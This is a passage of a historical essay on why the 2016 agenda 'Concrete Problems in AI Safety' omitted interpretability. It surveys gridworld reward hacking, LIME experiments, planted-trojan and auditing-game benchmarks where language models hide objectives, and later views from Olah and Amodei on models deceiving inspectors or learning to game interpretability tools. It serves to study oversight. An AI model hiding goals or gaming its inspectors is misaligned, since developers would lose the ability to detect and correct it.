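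Seventeen months after the agenda, Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind carried out much of its experimental programme in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). One of them was Victoria Krakovna, who had welcomed the 2016 list. A gridworld is a board of squares, here at most ten by ten, on which an agent moves one square at a time. In each environment, the agent receives a reward, R, and the researchers keep a second score, R*, that also reflects whether the agent behaved safely. The two scores differ in the tasks about faulty objectives.

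In the environment for side effects, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box blocks the direct path. Pushing it straight down traps it permanently in a corner, so R*, the score the designers cared about, includes a penalty of 10. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still used five of these environments, reports that the direct route earns a reward of R = 45 but only R* = 35. A detour that pushes the box sideways takes two more steps and earns 43 on both scores. An agent that maximizes only its reward therefore takes the direct route, which gains 2 points of R and loses 8 points of R* compared with the detour.

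Three more of the 2016 problems became games of this kind. For reward hacking, an agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. For distributional shift, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the researchers then move the bridge by one square for the test. For safe exploration, a robot that water would destroy has to find its way across an island without getting wet, even while it is learning.

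Leike and colleagues trained two recent RL algorithms on each task for a million steps. Both learned to trap the box and to wear the bucket, as the researchers had expected, because nothing in the algorithms was designed to deal with such problems. Both did badly at the lava lake once the bridge had moved, sometimes running straight at the lava. Both learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The environments gave later researchers a number to improve, as Amodei had wanted.

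Interpretability is missing from this set too, and here the researchers explained why. They left out several topics, including interpretability, formal verification and scalable oversight, because they found them "more difficult to specify" as gridworlds, not because they considered them unimportant.

This shows that a team of safety researchers could leave interpretability out because it was hard to turn into a test. But this was a different team with a narrower requirement, since each problem had to fit in a small gridworld. A topic could fail that requirement and still make a good experiment. Scalable oversight failed it too, but it was one of the five problems in 2016, and Leike and colleagues mentioned that OpenAI's collection of RL environments already had a cart-and-pole task for it.

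They also said that tests like theirs would not be enough, because a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence. They wanted to complement testing with interpretability and formal verification, which they said nobody had yet developed for deep RL.

### Why an explanation is hard to score

The designers of a gridworld write its hidden score, so they can check an agent's behaviour against it. A researcher who claims that a network recognises wolves by their ears usually has no ground truth to check the claim against, because nobody writes down what a network learns in training.

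Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, took up this difficulty eight months after the agenda appeared. Lipton had already complained that interpretability had no agreed meaning, and they added that there was little consensus on how to evaluate it for benchmarking. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and then looked for the best model of that type. Both approaches relied largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". That was reasonable up to a point, but it gave no way to tell whether, for instance, a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

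Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of why people want explanations suggests that this difficulty is to be expected, because interpretability is most useful where a complete score is hardest to write. They argued that the need for explanations arises when people cannot completely formalise the problem they want a system to solve. They distinguished this from uncertainty that can be quantified, such as engineers' uncertainty about where a missile is. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a clinical system may be designed to control cholesterol without anyone considering whether patients will follow the treatment. If people could write down everything that mattered, they could test for it directly and would have less use for an explanation.

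One could build a good defence of the 2016 omission on this. But Doshi-Velez and Kim did not conclude that interpretability was unsuited to experiments. They described three kinds:

- Experts do their real work with the help of explanations. Doctors might make diagnoses, for example, and the researchers would see whether they make fewer errors.
- Ordinary people do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input, and have to predict what the model will output, or say what would have to change for it to output something else.
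- Nobody takes part, and a formula stands in for human judgement. This is most appropriate once earlier experiments with people have supported the formula, though it may also suit a method that is not yet mature, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

The prediction task largely avoids the problem of ground truth, because anyone can check a prediction by running the model, without knowing how the network reasons. People who understand a model should be able to predict its behaviour better than people who do not. Inferring understanding from good predictions is riskier, since somebody could learn to predict a model's usual behaviour and still miss the rare case that causes an accident.

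### Huskies, wolves and snow

Some researchers had already run experiments on explanations before June 2016. In February of that year, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction by any classifier. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's answer, f(z), for each copy z. It then looks for a simple model g that gives similar answers, by minimising

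Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The simple model adds up contributions from only a few patches, perhaps ten. The patches that contribute most are the explanation.

To test whether such explanations help, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

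They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

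| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study was small and had other weaknesses. The same students answered twice about the same ten pictures, so a second look may have helped some of them. They also saw no good classifier for comparison. A tool that made people suspicious of every classifier would have lowered their trust just as well, although it would not have led them to notice the snow.

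Another experiment in the same paper did include a better classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from the raw posts and relied on clues such as header words, so it scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. The second learned from posts with many of those clues removed, and scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the websites. A developer who looked only at the scores on held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers' decisions and were good at picking the one that did better on the websites.

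This was an experiment on distributional shift, and it used explanations to anticipate a failure that the standard test had missed. In a further study, crowd workers marked words that the worse program should ignore. Each round had new workers, who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on it. After three rounds, the retrained programs did much better on the websites.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered. They limited each model to ten features for any one prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the models used. So four months before the agenda, they could get a ground truth either by planting a fault or by using a model they already understood.

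LIME explains a model's output by changing the input and never looks inside the network, unlike the work that the agenda cited under transparency. But the husky experiment could have tested other tools equally well. Somebody could have shown the students feature visualizations of the same classifier and counted how many students mentioned snow. The agenda's transparency entry does not cite LIME, and its authors may not have known about the method or considered it safety research.

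### What a sixth entry could have looked like

An interpretability section in the 2016 paper could have ended with its own "Potential Experiments" paragraph. The following example is invented, including the numbers.

Suppose a researcher trains 40 cleaning robots in simulation and plants a fault in 20 of them by changing the training examples so that any sheet of paper with a blue letterhead counts as rubbish. Inspectors have an hour with each robot's network to decide whether it has a fault and, if so, what triggers it. They may run the robots, but only in offices without such paper, where all 40 behave alike. Half the inspectors also have a visualization tool. If those with the tool find 14 of the 20 faults, those without it find 6, and each group wrongly flags 2 fault-free robots, then the tool has helped, and other researchers can try to improve on that result. Later versions could use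 several kinds of fault, and eventually faults that arose in training without being planted.

This proposal is at least as definite as the ones for reward hacking and safe exploration. It would also give Amodei his feedback loop, since the researcher would find out whether each inspector was right.

Someone could find a planted fault without understanding the network, just as an agent could learn to avoid breaking vases in a toy room without solving the problem of side effects. Amodei and colleagues worried that an agent might learn only how to pass a particular test, so they wanted a new obstacle course for every attempt and, eventually, success in completely new applications. Varying the planted faults would guard against the same problem in interpretability experiments.

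A better objection is that interpretability experiments need human inspectors, who are slow and have to be paid, while an agent can attempt a gridworld a million times unattended. Doshi-Velez and Kim agreed that test problems for interpretability would be harder to set up than ordinary datasets because people have to judge the results, but they thought crowdsourcing made this manageable.

The demand for experiments therefore did not rule interpretability out. It may still have put interpretability at a disadvantage, because the authors would have had to adapt an experiment from research on trust in classifiers or invent one, though they were willing to invent experiments for other topics.

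### Planted faults after 2016

Researchers later ran experiments much like the invented one. *What Do You See?* (2020) tested seven explanation methods on 36 image classifiers with planted faults, often called trojans or backdoors. For some classifiers, the trigger was a grey square in the picture, so the researchers knew exactly which pixels a good explanation should highlight. One score was the overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area the two covered.

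Such tests were slow to become normal practice. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) found that most work on interpretability tools still used ad hoc evaluations instead of standard benchmarks. It scored tools by whether they helped people rediscover planted triggers. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used a benchmark of this kind with 12 triggers, including a smiley emoji that made a classifier label almost any picture a bullfrog. It invited others to improve on the earlier research, in which crowd workers choosing from eight options had identified the triggers 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

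With language models, this kind of experiment became known as the auditing game, and Marks and others published a prominent version in 2025. In the usual form, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, habit or piece of knowledge, then measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it.

The auditor can now be an AI system, which removes much of the cost of human inspectors. *AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026) presented 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. An investigator agent examined them with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its replies, especially those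 that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. This result would disappoint many interpretability researchers, but it is the kind of correction that Amodei's feedback loop was supposed to provide.

Planted faults are a limited test for safety because how easy they are to find can depend on the training used to plant them. Conmy found large differences between training methods. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted faults would help as much with faults that arise naturally.

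Other benchmarks get their ground truth by intervening in the network rather than planting anything in it, much as Hilton and colleagues had done when they removed the buzzsaw feature from their game-playing agent. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) sets up two contests on language models. In the first, a method has to pick out the parts of a model that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition run on this benchmark, explains that the score depends on how faithfully those parts account for the model's behaviour, across selections of different sizes. In the second, a method has to find where the model stores a piece of information. The researchers then change what is stored there and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

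Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did no better in the second contest than the network's plain neurons. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool that rewrites a network's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. The method that did best was one where researchers specified which information to look for. In the later competition, new entries improved on the earlier methods in both contests.

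Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, alongside behavioural tests, if its methods produced claims that others could falsify, reproduce and use to predict what a model will do.

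## What have the authors said and done about interpretability since?

None of the six authors is known to have explained the omission. One of the best opportunities came in 2021, when Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Olah at length. In the episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Wiblin listed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among Olah's achievements, but neither man mentioned it again. In a second episode, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Wiblin asked for the highlights of Olah's years at Google Brain, and Olah talked about DeepDream.

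*The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei published in April 2025, gives a short history of the field from 2014 onwards but does not mention "Concrete Problems", which he co-wrote. Its only reference to 2016 is a footnote crediting other researchers with an idea about how networks store concepts.

Their silence about the omission is weak evidence, because nobody had asked either man about it. But both have described what interpretability was like in those years, and some of what they said bears on the possible explanations.

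### How Olah remembers the years around 2016

Olah wrote in a November 2019 comment on evhub's post about his views that he had been obsessed with the inside of neural networks for almost seven years, and that the first three or so had involved many false starts. Those early years ran from roughly 2013 to 2016, just before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared.

One of the dead ends he named was dimensionality reduction, which turns a network's long lists of numbers into a flat map people can look at. He had used it in *Visualizing Representations*, one of the four works the agenda cites under transparency.

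He was also critical of DeepDream, the subject of another of the four. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had not really understood what they had discovered, and compared them to somebody who picks up a distorted piece of glass and notices that it enlarges things, before anyone has made a microscope. In his 2019 comments, he estimated that he had needed about two more years to work out how to use DeepDream as a scientific tool. They published it in June 2015, so he would have reached that point about a year after the agenda.

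Olah's account is the best testimony from an author that interpretability was too immature in 2016, since he says he did not yet have a method he knew how to use. But he was looking back after better methods had shown him what the old ones lacked. In 2015 he had found DeepDream so exciting that he dropped all his other projects for it. He was also comparing his early work with his later work, not with research on side effects, which had no good method either and still got a section in the paper.

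His memories weaken the idea that the authors could safely leave interpretability to others. He told 80,000 Hours that when he started at Google Brain, which then had about 30 people, very few researchers were thinking about what goes on inside neural networks. He named two, Matthew Zeiler and Alex Mordvintsev, and said that Zeiler had more or less stopped. There were others, including the groups whose papers the agenda cites, but the field still seems to have been small.

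Olah also remembered much scepticism. He told 80,000 Hours that many years earlier, a colleague he respected had told him all interpretability research was "bullshit", though he thought this was stronger than the typical view. In his 2019 comments, he wrote that many people in 2013 had believed it was impossible to really understand a network that processes images. Amodei recalled that for decades the conventional wisdom had been that nobody could open these black boxes.

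In the second interview, Olah compared research to a market. People can work on problems that everyone agrees are important, or they can try to beat the market by working on something they think others undervalue. He put his own work in the second group because he believed that people could genuinely understand neural networks with enough effort, and he told 80,000 Hours that most others were not making that bet.

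A problem that most researchers undervalue is a poor fit for a paper meant to build consensus. In *Building Anthropic*, the speaker who seems to be Olah recalled collecting problems that people already agreed were reasonable. If he also thought in 2016 that most researchers undervalued interpretability, he may have expected that including it would reduce support for the paper. This is an inference from two recollections that don't refer to each other, and Olah was describing his research strategy in 2021.

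In 2018, he asked machine learning researchers at leading groups, the people he might have needed to persuade, what would make them care about interpretability. He reported in his comments that, even then, almost all of them wanted it to give them practical steps for improving their models, rather than to help with safety.

### The safety case Olah made in 2019

The user evhub is Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on learned goals. His post described four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in Olah's order of importance.

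The most important use of interpretability was to check a system before anyone deployed it. Engineers would examine what it had learned and, if that was dangerous, discard the system and train another. Hubinger called this a "mulligan", a golfer's term for a second try at a bad shot. In his maze example, engineers who found that their agent was looking for red things could start again before it met a blue door. Olah wanted such checks throughout development, so that engineers would not depend on a lucky discovery just before release. Hubinger added the condition that the system must not be actively trying to deceive the people inspecting it.

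Researchers usually improved their models by trying many changes and keeping whatever raised the benchmark score. Olah also hoped interpretability would let them design models deliberately, by learning why one model works and using that knowledge to build the next. This would also teach them how a model might fail. He expected attitudes to change as a result. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not think to worry about a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so.

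Interpretability could also let people give a model feedback on how it reaches an answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, which may do no visible harm until conditions change. But training on this feedback might teach the model to look good to inspectors without improving how it reasons.

Olah's last suggestion was to build "microscopes" instead of agents. Engineers would train a model only to make predictions, study what it had learned about the world, and then decide for themselves what to do. Hubinger's example was Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but someone using it as a microscope would want to study what it had learned about languages. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents and was mostly relying on the other three uses.

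In his comments, Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his "present views", but he did not say when he came to hold them. He credited many of the ideas to a wider group of researchers around the journal Distill, and said his colleague Nick Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI".

Other writings partly show when Olah had these ideas. He and his co-authors published the argument about feedback in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018. The microscope resembles the telescope in his January 2015 essay, in a passage that Hubinger quoted. The 2015 DeepDream post briefly mentioned checking what a network has learned. So the microscope was the idea Olah had developed at length before June 2016, and he later ranked it last as a contribution to safety. He may have thought of the others by then without publishing them.

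Olah also discussed reinforcement learning (RL), one of the agenda's interests, when a reader asked whether the preference for microscopes assumed that RL agents are generally more dangerous than other models. He answered that they have "a much wider range of accident concerns". If he already believed this in 2016, he could have seen research on image classifiers as marginal to a paper about accidents. By 2019, however, he was using the danger of agents as one argument for interpretability, because understanding predictive models might offer an alternative to building agents.

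According to Hubinger, Olah thought one of the biggest differences between him and many other people in AI safety was his belief that very strong interpretability was possible at all. Olah expected that people could in principle translate a network into readable computer code, although the code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He also expected models to become harder to interpret and then easier as they improved. In his view, very simple models are easy to read, and somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need. Stronger models have clearer concepts, until they surpass people and begin to use concepts that people do not have. His example was that InceptionV1, a later image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet. If he was right, Yosinski and colleagues, who studied a network nearly identical to AlexNet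 before 2016, had happened to choose one that was harder to interpret than some later models.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post in a later comment, accepted that checking, design and feedback were good reasons to work on interpretability, but he doubted that it would succeed with powerful systems. Olah's team had understood parts of a network by inspecting its neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect this to work for much larger networks. He added that Go players had learned a lot from the moves that strong programs recommend, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

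### Failures that nobody has thought of

By 2021, Olah was giving another reason for interpretability, one harder to fit into any list of problems. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to him that understanding a network would help people predict how it behaves when circumstances change. Olah gave the technical term for such a change, distributional shift, which is the last of the agenda's five problems. He then said the term did not emphasise his biggest concern enough and made it sound like a "very technical robustness issue".

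He was more worried that a model might be capable of doing what people want while pursuing a different goal. As an example, he said that large language models of the time sometimes answered a question wrongly but got it right when it was rephrased, so in some sense they had the right answer and did not give it. Smaller models did not show this problem, because they struggled to write anything coherent.

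Olah also put the concern more generally, as one about "unknown unknowns". People can test only for failures they have imagined, and he thought that looking inside a system might reveal some of the others.

Olah's best example was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. He and his colleagues found neurons in it that responded to nearly every characteristic protected by American discrimination law, including pregnancy, religion, age and disability. Researchers who study bias had mostly looked for bias by race and gender. Olah thought that a system built on CLIP could easily discriminate against parents, or against people with mental health problems, without anyone having thought to check. He also said he would never have guessed that about 5% of the model's last layer concerned geography.

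The neurons show that CLIP represents these characteristics, but not that it treats anyone unfairly. Olah did not want to remove the neurons, because a model may need to recognise offensive material to respond to it well. When Wiblin asked whether interpretability had ever helped anyone fix a system, Olah said it had caught things people might worry about, but he knew of no case where this had led to an improvement.

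"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named failures that people could already describe. Olah later argued that interpretability was valuable largely because it could find failures that nobody could yet describe. Interpretability may therefore have been left out because an agenda meant to be concrete had no obvious place for that kind of work, whatever Olah thought of his own field. But he made this argument five years after the paper, and he relied on language models that did not exist in 2016.

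Olah was still cautious about safety in general, telling 80,000 Hours that he was not very confident about what the problem was and that, looking back, he had often been wrong about it. He also called interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not agreed on the important questions or on how to recognise a good answer. Researchers trained in machine learning wanted a score, while those who study how people use computers wanted to ask whether an explanation helped. Olah wanted falsifiable claims about a network.

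By then his team understood small parts of networks well enough to replace the trained numbers with ones they had written by hand and get a part that did the same job. That is a much stricter test than judging a picture by eye. The largest part they had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was more than 50% optimistic about closing this gap, but admitted he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

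### What three of the other authors wrote

Christiano returned to the subject in February 2018 in a blog post, *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*, about models that behave well on average but might fail catastrophically on a rare input. He discussed three approaches: adversarial training, verification and interpretability. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed the first two as remedies in its main sections. Christiano now treated interpretability as a remedy too.

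Steinhardt and Schulman drew up a new list of problems in 2021 with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Its four problems are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness means withstanding unusual or hostile conditions, and alignment means getting models to pursue the right objectives. Systemic safety concerns the wider setting in which people use AI, such as computer security and the quality of institutions' decisions.

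Interpretability has no heading of its own, though it would fit naturally under monitoring. Monitoring covers detecting unusual inputs and misuse, getting models to report their confidence accurately and honestly, and finding hidden functions, such as a planted backdoor or an unexpected ability. Looking inside a model could help with all of these, especially finding hidden functions.

In 2021, five years after the first agenda, two of its authors again left interpretability out of the headings, although its methods were much better by then and the field much larger. Immaturity and a lack of experiments are therefore less plausible reasons for the omission than they were in 2016. A simpler reason is that both agendas list goals, and interpretability is one way of achieving them. The comparison has limits, since Hendrycks was the first author in 2021 and neither Olah nor Amodei took part.

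### Amodei's case in 2025

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that people are building AI systems they do not understand, and that this is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He compared building these systems to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for growth but do not design the result.

He then traced several dangers to this lack of understanding. Developers cannot predict whether a model will act against their intentions, so they struggle to rule it out. Asking the model is unreliable because it might deceive them. They also cannot find every trick users might use to extract dangerous information, because they discover each one only by trying it. The lack of understanding hides evidence of danger too, so people who disagree about the risk are left arguing about theory. He added that the same lack of understanding keeps AI out of some useful work, such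 as mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation.

Amodei wrote that many of the risks of modern AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". In 2016, he and his co-authors had sorted accidents into three categories, none of which was about opacity. He seems to have changed his mind substantially.

Amodei's change of view may be smaller than it looks. Most of the consequences of opacity he described are things people cannot foresee, prevent or prove. If a model deceives its users, it learned to do so in training, and opacity kept people from noticing. In 2016 he could have accepted that opacity makes accidents harder to find and still left it off a list of their causes.

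In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei stated the difference more clearly. Engineers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, which they keep separate so that the model cannot simply learn the test. Amodei proposed using interpretability to test whether a model has good aims, and methods such as "scalable supervision" to train it. Scalable supervision is close to scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper. This is the closest he has come to explaining why interpretability and scalable oversight might belong on different lists, but he was giving advice about testing models, not explaining the 2016 paper.

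The analogy also led Amodei to disagree in part with Olah's 2019 proposal. He warned developers to be very hesitant about training a model directly on what interpretability tools show, because the model might learn to get good results from the tools, which would then no longer be an independent test. Olah had listed this kind of feedback among the benefits of interpretability, though he had recognised the same danger.

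Amodei's essay was urgent partly because of recent results. He wrote that he had become increasingly focused on interpretability "over the last few months". Researchers at Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion. They had also begun to trace how features combine. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated "Texas" and then "Austin".

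He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but his own forecast was less ambitious. He would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He feared this would be too late, because he thought extremely powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The evidence from 2026 does not suggest that the 2027 goal is close. In the AuditBench experiments, for instance, an AI investigator was best at finding hidden behaviour when it used tools that did not examine the model's internals.

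### What can later conduct prove about 2016?

If the authors changed their minds about how much opacity matters, the omission of interpretability probably reflected what they considered a safety problem in 2016. Amodei's essay fits this explanation best. Steinhardt's record fits it badly, since he had made a safety case for transparency in 2015 and still co-wrote two agendas without a section on it. By July 2017, 13 months after "Concrete Problems", Amodei had also named transparency as an area where he wanted more work, which leaves little time for him to have changed his mind.

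The methods may have changed more than the authors' views did. If so, the better explanations for the omission are that interpretability was immature or that its results were hard to test. Olah's memory of false starts and Amodei's statement that recent advances had made him more hopeful both support this. However, Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company in 2021, before most of the advances Amodei described, so progress cannot be the only reason for their interest.

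The systems the authors worried about also changed. In 2016 they were thinking about robots and game-playing agents. In 2021 Olah's main worry was language models that have the right answer but do not give it, and in 2025 Amodei's was models that deceive people. Interpretability matters most when behaviour is misleading, and the authors had little reason in 2016 to fear that a cleaning robot would mislead anyone about its aims. This would support the explanation that they chose problems with a particular kind of system in mind.

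It is also possible that some of them had always considered interpretability important for safety and left it out for practical reasons. They may have thought it would continue without their help, or that sceptical colleagues would not accept it. Olah's career is consistent with this, because interpretability remained his main subject and he later founded a team for it at OpenAI. But safety was never his only motive, so his career doesn't prove that he held this view. He wrote in 2019 that he was probably driven more by the beauty of the subject than by optimism about it.

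The later statements also come from people with a stake in interpretability. Amodei runs a company that made interpretability one of its main priorities, and he wrote that the company would try to use it to gain a commercial advantage. He may be right about its importance, but his stake is a reason not to assume that he held the same view in 2016. If he and Olah had founded a company devoted to formal verification, readers today might be asking why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had no section on that.
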